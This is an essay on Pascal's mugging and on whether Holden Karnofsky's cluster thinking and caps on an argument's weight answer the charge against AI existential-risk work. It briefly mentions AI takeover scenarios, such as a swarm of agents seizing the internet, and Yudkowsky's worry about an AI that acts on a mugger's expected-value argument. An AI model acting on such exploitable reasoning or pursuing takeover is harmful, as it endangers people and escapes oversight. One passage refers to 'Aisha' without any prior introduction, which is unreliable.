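# Whether limiting the weight of any single argument answers the charge that AI risk work is Pascal's mugging

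## Pascal's mugging and the charge against AI risk work

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A stranger asks for a small payment and, without evidence, promises an enormous benefit for paying or threatens an enormous harm for refusing. Anyone who decides by multiplying stakes by probabilities seems to have to pay. Hardly anyone thinks paying is sensible, but philosophers still disagree about which step of the reasoning to reject.

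Critics say that people who work on existential risk from artificial intelligence are like someone who pays Pascal's mugger, an objection known here as the Pascalian charge. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and many researchers, donors and AI companies now spend time and money on the possibility that advanced AI will cause either outcome. According to the critics, these people start from a small or made-up probability, multiply it by the value of the whole human future, and find that the product exceeds the value of any ordinary good cause.

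### The mugger's arithmetic

An option's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The bet's expected value is half of $6 minus half of $4, or $1, while refusing it is worth nothing. Someone who maximises expected value takes the bet and, over many tosses, gains about $1 per toss. People who follow the same rule stay out of casinos and don't buy lottery tickets. The rule has a good record in ordinary life, which is why its failure in Pascal's mugging bothers people.

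Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, named the problem in a 2007 blog post. *Pascal's mugging*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), turns it into a dialogue with numbers that are easier to follow. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return ten times that amount tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at one in a thousand, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the amount. Pascal reasonably replies that he might get 100 livres, but that the man is far less likely to be able to produce 20,000.

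So the mugger claims to have magical powers and instead asks how probable it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. He loses his wallet as a result, because that probability applies to every promise and the mugger can choose how much to promise. Pascal values it at one happy day, so a promise of more than 10^16 happy days has a higher expected value than keeping the wallet.

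| Happy days promised | Pascal's probability | Expected gain in days | Gain minus the wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^-16 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 10^16 | 10^-16 | 1 | 0 |
| 10^18 | 10^-16 | 100 | 99 |
| 10^18 | 10^-22 | 0.0001 | −0.9999 |
| 10^24 | 10^-22 | 100 | 99 |

Bostrom's mugger describes the deal in the second row as fair, then offers the more generous one in the third. The last two rows show that if Pascal becomes a million times more sceptical, the mugger can compensate by adding six zeros to his promise, since nothing limits how much he can promise. Paying has positive expected value whenever the promise exceeds the price divided by the probability. For any probability above zero, that threshold is finite, so a large enough promise always exceeds it.

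Pascal's first instinct still looks right, because if his probability fell at least as fast as the promise grew, the expected gain would never rise. But it is hard to find a principled reason for the probability to fall that fast, and Yudkowsky (2007) showed in *Pascal's Mugging* that one respectable candidate fails. His stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are mathematical shorthand for very fast growth. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes, and the fourth arrow repeats that kind of leap.

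If probabilities follow a formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less likely the longer its shortest description. Each extra binary digit halves the probability, so a hypothesis that takes 1,000 digits to state starts at roughly 10^-301. Magic powers from outside the Matrix need a long description, which greatly lowers the probability. The number of victims barely lowers it further, because 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

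One of his readers objected that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if paid, so the two possibilities cancel. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict, and that with stakes this large, even the slightest difference in probability settles the decision. The cancelling objection works better against Pascal's original wager, in which he recommended believing in God for the sake of an infinite reward. A critic of that wager can point to rival gods, whose infinite rewards are all the same size. The mugger's stakes are finite, so they cancel only if the probabilities match exactly.

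Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay, and he left the problem open. He worried about an AI whose program consists of this calculation, because it would act on the result where a person would laugh the stranger off. The losses would not stop at five dollars. As Gwern points out, the mugger can return with the same offer until his victim is broke, or ask for help with a bombing instead.

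### The argument from 10^52 lives

Bostrom also wrote the passage that most invites the comparison with AI risk work. In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he estimates that a technologically mature civilisation could produce at least 10^52 future lives. He then gives this estimate only a 1 percent chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. Reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, would therefore save 10^30 expected lives.

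The paper gives a smaller figure, a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. A reader asked about the gap on a forum for effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation. In the thread, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, someone reran the sum, got 10^30 and joked about "a minor factor of ten billion". An error of that size would ruin a calculation in most fields. Here it makes no difference to the advice, which suggests that the probabilities had very little influence on it.

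Bostrom also gives a more conservative estimate, which leaves out space colonies and minds that run as software. It puts the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10^16 lives, so cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes this passage at the start of his series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, which argues that such estimates are inflated.

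Bostrom's argument differs from his mugger's in that readers can examine the estimates behind his stake, which concern what a civilisation could sustain, but have only the mugger's word for the mugger's. He also does not claim that the effect of existential risk work is as small as 10^-20, only that even an effect that small would be worth a great deal. But anyone who accepts this has agreed to act on a probability of 10^-20, which is all a mugger needs them to do.

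In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour imagines how the next conversation might go. A stranger in a pub hands a descendant of Pascal some pages by Bostrom and others on the long-term future. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time, and Earth stays habitable for a billion years, about ten quadrillion (10^16) people could still come to exist. The stranger then explains that a secret group is preparing a lethal plague, and that the brewery that makes the local ale also makes the only vaccine and is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion, so with ten quadrillion lives at stake, buying a pint would save ten lives in expectation.

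Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 percent chance of dying of something else before the billion years are up. This divides the answer by a hundred, but the remaining tenth of a life is still a bargain for £2, so he buys the pint. The stranger then tells him that every action has some minute chance of bringing on a catastrophe. A driver who passes an embassy on the way to the shops might collide with the envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal can invent an equally silly story about another road, but he has no reason to think the two stories are exactly equally likely, and any difference decides which road he takes.

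### Four forms of the charge

People who say "Pascal's mugging" about AI risk do not all mean the same thing, and a good answer to one of them can leave another untouched. It helps to split the expected value of a piece of work into factors. Let p be the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe if nobody does the work, d the share of that probability which the work removes, and V the value that the catastrophe would destroy. The work is then worth p × d × V. Four different complaints go by the mugger's name:

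- (a) The probability of an AI catastrophe, p, is tiny.
- (b) The probability that a given person or grant changes the outcome, p × d, is tiny, even if p is not.
- (c) The probabilities are guesses with nothing behind them.
- (d) Once extinction is on the scale, V outweighs everything else, whatever the evidence.

Form (a) is an empirical claim, and the evidence that would answer it concerns how capable AI systems will become and whether people could keep control of them. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker comes close to making this claim. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, part of an exchange this autumn with the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast, Pinker (2026) called most of the "doomer scenarios" preposterous, starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. He gives no probability. Dismissing particular scenarios is also a weaker claim than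 assigning a low p, because p is the total probability of catastrophe by any route, including routes nobody has written down.

Alexander is not arguing from a tiny probability. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports Alexander's estimates of the probability of human extinction by AI as between one in five and one in three. One of Pinker's arguments against such figures is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising until it reaches omniscience. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. This is a reasonable case for very capable AI, but it does not yet show that such an AI would kill anyone, and the probability of extinction depends on that too.

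The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, that people would have to be "incredible idiots" to let technology reach the point of doing away with them. He called this very unlikely but not impossible. Yet he signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. "Very unlikely" can mean one in a hundred or one in a quadrillion, and it can be sensible to act on a risk of one in a hundred.

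Form (b) still applies even if p is large. Suppose p is 10 percent and a donation removes a billionth of it. The donor then has a one in ten billion chance of making the difference, which again looks like the mugger's offer. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Pascal's mugging* compares this to voting. Someone who votes in an election also acts on a very small chance of deciding it, and few people consider that a Pascal's mugging.

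The comparison with voting helps up to a point. The odds of casting the deciding vote depend on the number of voters and the closeness of the race, and no stranger can improve the case for voting by naming a bigger number. To answer (b), people who work on AI risk would need odds with a similar basis. If 10,000 people together lowered the risk by one percentage point, the average contribution would be one in a million, which is far larger than 10^-16. But somebody has to show that their joint effort lowers the risk at all. Elections don't have this problem, because everyone knows which side a vote helps.

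Most of the current criticism takes form (c). Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* complains that employees of AI companies label themselves under-10-percent or over-50-percent people without a framework for assigning such probabilities. The column compares them to founders pitching to venture capitalists, who fund ten fantastical plans because one might succeed. Michael Shermer, introducing *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), a podcast episode with Pinker, also asks where the precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* looks at expert estimates ranging from 0.1 to 100 percent and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

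Pinker gave the most developed version of the charge in a 2023 dialogue with Hanania, which the blog post *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quotes. He said that people who worry about AI extinction begin with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another, and that the result "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals". The arithmetic supports him. If each step in a seven-step argument is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is 21 percent likely. If each is 50 percent likely, the conclusion is 0.8 percent likely. Few people could say with confidence whether a given step in an argument about future technology is 80 or 50 percent likely, and over seven steps that difference changes the probability of the conclusion by a factor of about 27.

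The same calculation can also understate the risk, since a catastrophe may have several routes and a single chain counts only one. Form (c) is also hard to use to dismiss the risk, because if nobody has grounds for putting it at 10 percent, nobody has grounds for putting it at one in a quadrillion either. The Talking Points Memo column seems to accept this, since it warns readers against dismissing the alarm as industry propaganda.

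Better evidence for the numbers would answer (c), and so would an argument that every defensible number leads to the same decision. A reader of Hanania's article suggested something like the second argument, saying that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for much the same policy. That is plausible, but less so as the bottom of the range drops towards zero.

Form (d) is about how people make decisions, so no discovery about AI would settle it. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (September 2026) makes the charge in this form, arguing that when human extinction is on one side of a calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other becomes tolerable. The severity of an outcome is little evidence of its likelihood, and the article argues that the case should rest on likelihood. It directly criticizes a 12 September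 essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised the possibility that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

The article's model of how to behave comes from 1942, when scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the Trinity test went ahead in 1945.

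It is a good example, but it does not fully support the article's title. The physicists took the idea seriously as a bare possibility, without extraordinary evidence of danger, and kept going until they had strong evidence of safety. AI developers have no calculation of that kind. Still, the complaint about scale holds wherever someone defends a policy by the size of V alone, as Balfour's Pascal must when he chooses his grocer. An answer would need either a way of deciding in which the size of a stake cannot settle the decision by itself, or a case for AI risk work that does not depend on an astronomical V.

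### The quick reply

People in the field answer that their probabilities are not small. For *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was in the next decade. They gave figures like 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes 99. Nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion but that the septillions of people who might otherwise live made it worth acting on anyway. Brennan argues that people deal with probabilities like 10 percent every day. If the library gives out free ice cream one day a week and nobody remembers which day, it is sane to drop in and look.

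Brennan's own estimate is lower, perhaps 1 percent, but Brennan does not find that Pascalian either, since about 1 percent of Americans are in prison and about 1 percent of people have red hair. Many of the people building AI give a numerical probability when asked whether their product might kill everyone, a question that would baffle engineers who work on malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries.

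This refutes one version of (a), the idea that people in AI safety knowingly bet on a minuscule chance because the prize is so large, since they say they do not. Whether p really is 10 percent is a separate question. The answers of Brennan's respondents are poor evidence on it because, as Brennan points out, people who look into the evidence and conclude that AI will soon kill everyone are more likely to take jobs trying to prevent it than people who conclude otherwise.

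Form (b) is unaffected. A commenter on Brennan's post, who also works in AI safety, pointed out that the risk may be substantial while a typical person can have only a vanishingly small influence on it. Form (c) is, if anything, stronger than before, because guesswork would produce estimates like these, ranging from 1 to 99 percent among people with access to much the same evidence.

Whether the charge applies to (d) depends on what the person does next. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that everyone now alive will die within ten years has a strong reason to act, even without considering future generations. Someone who starts from the same 10 percent and then multiplies by 10^52 is open to the charge of Pascal's mugging. The two steps are also in tension, since a civilisation that faces a high risk of extinction is less likely to have a vast future to protect. But a stake that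 large can still dominate after correcting for this, as Balfour's Pascal found when he divided by a hundred.

The reply that would address (d) directly is to change how arguments are weighed. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has proposed a way to do this that he calls cluster thinking, which means consulting several perspectives and limiting the weight of each according to how robust it is. This limits how much a weakly supported argument can affect a decision, however high the claimed stakes.

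Does a cap of this kind answer the Pascalian charge, and if so, in which of its forms? Would it also lead people to dismiss true warnings? The physicists of 1942 started with a strange idea and the largest stake imaginable, before they had done any calculation. A limit strict enough to rule out the mugger's claim might have ruled out their concern too.

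## How cluster thinking limits what one argument can do

By 2014 GiveWell was trying to compare charities with almost nothing in common, such as those working on bednets in Africa, climate research and campaigns against factory farming. Its staff scored each option on several criteria. In practice no single criterion could decide the result, even when a high enough score on it should in theory have outweighed every weakness elsewhere. Some people found this odd in an organisation that wanted to do as much good as possible with each dollar. Karnofsky defended the practice that June in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*.

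Sequence thinking bases a decision on one model of the world. The thinker breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess at each and accepts whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking uses several models, which Karnofsky also calls perspectives. A perspective can be an elaborate calculation or a crude generalisation such as "plans like this usually go badly". The thinker works out which choice each perspective supports, then weighs these conclusions against each other, giving less weight to the less reliable ones.

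### Vaccines or space

Karnofsky's example is a choice between two charities. One vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, and the other funds basic research to improve the odds that people eventually colonise space.

For the vaccine charity, a sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar from the cost of a vaccination and the reduction in a child's risk of death. He halves the estimate in case the cost figure is too low or the evidence too optimistic, then halves it again for doubts about the organisation's competence, which leaves a quarter of the original.

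For the space charity, he multiplies the improvement in the odds of colonisation by the number of lives he thinks colonisation is worth, then divides by the charity's budget. He cuts the result by 95 percent because it is speculative, by 75 percent for doubts about competence, by 80 percent because experts seem to prefer the vaccine charity, and by another 95 percent because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. These cuts leave one part in 8,000 of the original estimate. But the vaccine estimate has shrunk too, so the space charity still comes out ahead if its original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's.

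Karnofsky leaves the quantities as letters, so suppose that vaccination saves a life for $4,000 before the discounts and $16,000 after them, and that the space charity spends $1 million a year to improve the odds of colonisation by one in a trillion. If colonisation is worth 10^20 lives, the charity saves 100 lives per dollar before the discounts and one life for $80 after them, which makes it 200 times as cost-effective as vaccination. A doubter could cut the estimate by another 99 percent and the charity would still be twice as cost-effective. If someone then revised the 10^20 lives to 10^23, it would be 2,000 times as cost-effective. Bostrom's mugger overcomes Pascal's scepticism in the same way, by raising the promised payoff.

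A cluster thinker has the same information, including both calculations, but arranges it differently:

| Perspective | Charity favoured | Confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of saving a life by vaccination | Vaccines | Fairly high |
| Estimated value of space research, after discounts | Space | Low |
| Quality of the organisation | Vaccines | Fair |
| Expert opinion | Vaccines | Fair |
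| Track record of similar charities | Vaccines | Fair |

The cluster thinker chooses the vaccine charity, and raising the estimated value of colonisation from 10^20 to 10^23 lives doesn't change his choice, because the larger estimate is as doubtful as the smaller one. The sequence thinker treats expert opinion as a discount on the space estimate, which a big enough estimate can offset, while the cluster thinker treats it as a separate consideration whose weight doesn't depend on that estimate. He can also choose a charity without deciding how likely or how valuable space colonisation is. Karnofsky recommends cluster thinking for making better decisions, which he distinguishes from reaching correct beliefs.

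The combined answer depends a lot on how the thinker draws up the list. If experts favour the vaccine charity because similar charities have a good record, the last two rows count one fact twice. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, raised a version of this problem in the comments on the GiveWell post. Adding a slight variant of a model already on the list can change the combined answer, even though the variant provides little new information. Karnofsky agreed, and thought the best solution was to keep track of how much the models depend on each other.

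### The three-level rule

Karnofsky calls this way of limiting an uncertain perspective "sandboxing", after the computing practice of running untrusted software in an enclosed space so that it can't damage the rest of the system. His example is a low-certainty argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty. He gives it no more weight than if it claimed a factor of 10. He accepts that this can look strange, because "this charity is better run" may count for as much as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important", depending on how robust each claim is.

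The post describes the winning charity as having more "certainty-weighted" factors in its favour, which could suggest that only certainty counts. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, objected that importance should count too. Karnofsky replied on 21 June 2014 that he had used the phrase as shorthand, and gave a more exact rule. "Extraordinarily uncertain arguments can only matter a little," he wrote. Under this rule, a moderately certain argument that something is very important can matter a lot, and a highly certain argument that something is overwhelmingly important can matter overwhelmingly.

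Under this rule, an argument's robustness limits how much weight it can have, and within that limit the stakes count as usual. An argument that is certain but concerns a trivial matter still has little weight. But the rule includes no numbers, so two people can both accept it and still disagree about whether the case for AI risk work is extraordinarily uncertain or moderately certain. The answer determines whether the case can have a little weight or a lot.

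### What the cap does not do

The cap on an argument's weight depends on how robust the argument is, so a huge claim with robust support can still have a huge effect. Karnofsky uses "robustness" to mean roughly the odds that a conclusion would hold up if he had more information, more perspectives or more intelligence. He admits that this definition is loose, but he distinguishes robustness from precision, since an exact-looking figure can rest on a guess.

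Persuading a cluster thinker requires making the argument more robust, not just showing that it has no obvious flaw. Karnofsky gives the example of the claim that donations do more good in poor countries than in rich ones. He took it more seriously after learning that people he respected mostly agreed, that aid agencies had helped to eradicate smallpox, and that careful, sceptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were higher than the charities' own figures but still impressively low. He gave the argument more weight even though the claimed benefit had become smaller.

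The cap also doesn't treat an uncertain outcome as an improbable one. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) compares a fair coin flip for $100 with an investment that pays $100 if a business he knows little about goes public. His best guess is a 60 percent chance that it will, which he lowers to 50 percent to be careful. Both bets then have an expected value of $50, but learning more could greatly change his estimate for the business and would hardly change his estimate for the coin. Someone who has lost money on two-thirds of past investments might sensibly take the coin flip and refuse the business.

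He can refuse it without calling its success unlikely. It is just as uncertain that the business will fail to go public, and the two outcomes can't both be improbable. Karnofsky also warns against the opposite habit, in which people feel too unsure to give any claim less than one chance in a million. When a charity is supposed to save 10^50 lives, they credit it with an expected 10^44. Their uncertainty leaves them sure that the charity is overwhelmingly valuable. He doesn't object to long shots as such, and says he always saw GiveWell as one.

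Cluster and sequence thinkers reach the same conclusion when one calculation is robust enough. Experts are sometimes wrong and long-standing trends end, so a good calculation can outweigh expert opinion and past trends. In some areas of science and engineering, a single chain of reasoning is enough. If the estimate for space research were as sound as an engineer's calculation of the load on a bridge, the cluster thinker would choose the space charity too.

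### Regression to normality

Karnofsky often combines the cap with regression to normality, which means asking for more robust support the stranger an argument's practical implications are. One way to do this is to add "conventional wisdom is right and normal things are good" to the list of perspectives. He describes the two ideas as loosely linked, and a person can adopt the cap without regression to normality. For example, a flimsy argument for switching from one vaccine charity to another gets a low cap even though switching is not strange.

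Karnofsky concedes that regression to normality can make people conform to terrible beliefs, so it needs its own defence. He thinks effective altruists often do too little of it and most other people do far too much. What counts as normal also changes over time, so an argument can pass the test just because people have got used to it. A critic who calls AI risk bizarre is relying on regression to normality, and the cap on any single argument's weight doesn't by itself support that complaint.

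### Testing the reasons for a cap

Karnofsky's first objection to sequence thinking is that one bad step can make the conclusion badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together favour signing up for cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He gave each proposition a probability between 50 and 80 percent. If one that he put at 80 percent should have been one in 100,000, the combined probability should be 80,000 times lower. A condition that Hanson forgot could cause an equally large error. Karnofsky expects that correcting such errors will more often favour ordinary behaviour than unusual behaviour.

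But multiplying steps can also make a probability too low, as Yudkowsky argues in *The multiple stage fallacy*. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance and arrived at about 2 percent. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two. Traders on prediction markets put it at 74 percent. According to Yudkowsky, people who multiply stages often forget that a candidate who has survived four of them is probably stronger than they thought. They also overlook other routes to the same result and hesitate to call any stage 90 percent likely, so a long enough list can make anything look improbable.

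Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's cryonics estimate an egregious example. Kaufman replied that he had made each step conditional on the earlier ones, and that he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. That is reasonable, since one nomination is weak evidence, but it does show that a long chain of steps can err in either direction.

The effect of an error also depends on what the chain is supposed to establish. If one of Hanson's steps fails, cryonics is worth less. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) deals with safety reports on particle physics experiments, where a flaw in the argument can hide a danger. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its reasoning is flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported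 figure. Karnofsky is right to distrust long chains, including those that conclude there is little danger.

His second reason is that good forecasting systems combine several models and stop any one of them from dominating. If one component differed from the others by a factor of 10^10, the most likely explanation would be a coding error. He cites Silver's writing about "foxes", forecasters who draw on many kinds of information instead of one big idea.

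The research on combining forecasts mostly supports him. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of it and concludes that combined forecasts are substantially better on average than individual ones. Simple averages are hard to beat. When forecasts vary widely, dropping the most extreme ones or moving them closer to the rest also works well. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for AI forecasters, with a pair of weaker language models beating the strongest model in 11 of 16 comparison groups.

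However, adding more perspectives doesn't always help. Peng and colleagues got no consistent improvement from adding further models, and *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) notes that the average of a group of professional forecasters is often only modestly better than a member picked at random. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) searched for the best team of AI forecasters and found that Grok 4 was the hardest member to replace. It ranked only third on its own, but its predictions differed most from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that dropping either one barely affected the team's performance. This fits Cotton-Barratt's warning about counting near-copies of a model as separate perspectives.

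Holding back extreme answers has less support. Statisticians who "winsorize" their data replace the most extreme values with a less extreme limit. If those values are genuine, as with the richest households, capping them changes the population described, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) tests 90 ways of forecasting large losses on the FTSE 100, an index of big British companies. Those forecasts were generally not extreme enough, and the problem grew over time.

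Averages can be too cautious as well. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), when forecasters have very different information, their average is under-confident and should be moved further from the usual value. Suppose two doctors start from even odds, run independent tests and each put a diagnosis at 80 percent. Their combined evidence supports about 94 percent. A cluster thinker with several independent arguments for the same conclusion may therefore need to be more confident in it than any one of them justifies.

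Most of these forecasters could also check their answers against what happened. Donors usually can't because, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out, they are often trying to predict something nobody has been able to measure. The forecasting research is a good reason to consult several models, but it helps donors very little in deciding how low to set a cap.

Karnofsky's third reason concerns people who know that their judgment is impaired. Someone drunk might work out that jumping from a height has a high expected value. He could discount the estimate to allow for being drunk, but he would choose the discount with the same impaired judgment. An absolute limit on how far he will act on a strange argument is much safer. Karnofsky thinks some of this caution suits nearly everyone, and he applies it to harmful acts in particular, where he thinks the case for the ends should be more robust the worse the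 means are.

Philosophers disagree about how far evidence that someone's thinking may be impaired should change their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot who reaches a conclusion about her flight from her dials, gauges and maps, then learns that she is at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs thinking. Some philosophers say that she should become less confident, because it would be reckless to head out over the Pacific. Others say that her dials, gauges and maps support the conclusion as strongly as they did before. Karnofsky largely doesn't need to settle this dispute, because his cap limits an argument's effect on what people do, without settling what they should believe.

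The evidence of impairment has to be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a known practical joker who says, with a smirk, that he has slipped someone a hallucinogen. That person shouldn't start doubting everything. Most people who weigh an argument about AI are in neither Aisha's position nor the drunk's. They have only the general knowledge that clever people often fool themselves. The drunk can also safely stay where he is, but when the question is whether a danger exists, carrying on as normal may be the risky choice.

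### What sequence thinking is for

Karnofsky still thinks the world needs more of both cluster thinking and sequence thinking, especially sequence thinking. Sequence thinkers state their assumptions openly, so others can challenge them, and can follow an argument further than conventional wisdom would allow. He thinks they often seem naive about a subject at first but end up understanding it more deeply. He prefers sequence thinking for exploring and discussing ideas, and cluster thinking for making the final choice.

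He had made the opposite mistake himself. He at first resisted several ideas because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic, but later found that people had researched them far more thoroughly than he had assumed. These included the case for aid to poor countries and the view of effective altruists focused on the long-term future about which global catastrophic risks are most worrying. He had capped the weight of these arguments too low because he had misjudged how robust they were, and he could not have learned this from the method without further investigation.

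For this reason he will sometimes act on a new idea that he expects to be partly wrong, but only if the bet helps people test and improve the idea and doesn't crowd out more promising bets. He says he started GiveWell in this spirit. Its first charity recommendations in 2006 and 2007 relied on over-optimistic estimates, but supporting them helped GiveWell grow and develop better methods.

### Toner's worry about rationalisation

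Karnofsky noticed that an intelligent cluster thinker, when asked to explain a view, may give a single unconvincing reason because their view really rests on many patterns that are difficult to list. Helen Toner, who later served on OpenAI's board, liked the point but commented that this looks a lot like rationalisation. People who are rationalising also replace a refuted argument with another, however little it had to do with their original view. She asked how to tell the difference, in oneself and in others.

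Karnofsky replied the same day, 12 June 2014, that this is often hard to decide and that he makes mistakes in both directions. He usually needs a lot of thought and information to decide, and until then he gives the person's view an intermediate weight. He wanted sequence thinkers to be slower to dismiss people who have otherwise shown themselves credible.

This is sensible advice about other people, but it doesn't help much with one's own rationalising, which worried Beckstead at least as much. If he had ten arguments for a view and lost one, he could tell himself that he still had nine. He suggested that a good cluster thinker should re-examine the other arguments whenever one is badly weakened. Karnofsky agreed about the danger but added that sequence thinkers can rationalise too, although critics can check their reasoning more easily.

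The problem comes up on both sides of the argument about AI. A sceptic might start with "machines can't do that", move on to "the experts disagree" and finish with "people have always predicted doom". A supporter of AI risk work can switch arguments just as easily. Either might be honestly weighing several perspectives. But an honest cluster thinker who loses an argument should become at least slightly less confident, even if their decision stays the same. If that never happens, Toner's suspicion is probably correct.

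## The arithmetic of a cap

Karnofsky first argued for something like a cap in 2011, three years before he wrote about cluster thinking. He believed it followed from Bayes's rule, the formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. If so, anyone who handles probabilities consistently already has a cap and doesn't need to add one. He was partly right, because Bayes's rule always shrinks a doubtful estimate, but it caps the result only with a further assumption about how estimates go wrong.

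### Reviews of beer and estimates of charity

A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. Karnofsky used this example in GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, along with the method of BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. The site in effect gave every beer ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, and averaged them with the real ones. A beer with one five-star review then scores 3.78, and a beer with 100 five-star reviews scores 4.88.

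This Bayesian adjustment moves an estimate toward the prior, which is what one believed before seeing the estimate, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. How far to move it is a judgment call. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews. Karnofsky believed that the site had once used more, and that little-known beers overtook mainstream ones when it lowered the number. Charity evaluators have a harder job, because nobody knows how much good the average charitable dollar does, or even which charities belong in the average.

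Karnofsky's model for charities uses two bell curves. The prior describes how much good a donation usually does. He set its mean at 0 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 1, so an average charity scores 0 and a charity that scores 1 is in the top 16 percent. The other curve describes the error in the estimate. If the estimate is X and its error has a standard deviation of s, the adjusted value is

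X / (1 + s²)

Amodei, who later worked at Anthropic, did the mathematics at GiveWell's request. An estimate of 10 with an error of 0.1 becomes 9.9, so you can take it almost literally. With an error of 1 it becomes 5, and with an error of 10, about 0.1.

### Where the ceiling comes from

A large enough estimate still gives a large result under that formula. If the error stays at 10, the formula divides every estimate by 101, so an estimate of 100 becomes about 1 and an estimate of a million becomes about 9,900.

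Karnofsky derived his ceiling by assuming that the error grows with the estimate. He considered a guess so rough that the right figure could easily be zero or twice as high, so he set the error equal to the estimate, X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). The table compares this with a fixed error and with an error that grows more slowly.

| Estimate X | Adjusted value if the error is X | If the error is always 10 | If the error is X/10 |
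|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

When the error equals the estimate, the adjusted value reaches its maximum of 0.5 at X = 1 and then falls, so a more extravagant claim counts for less than a modest one. This is stricter than the cap in cluster thinking, under which the two would count equally.

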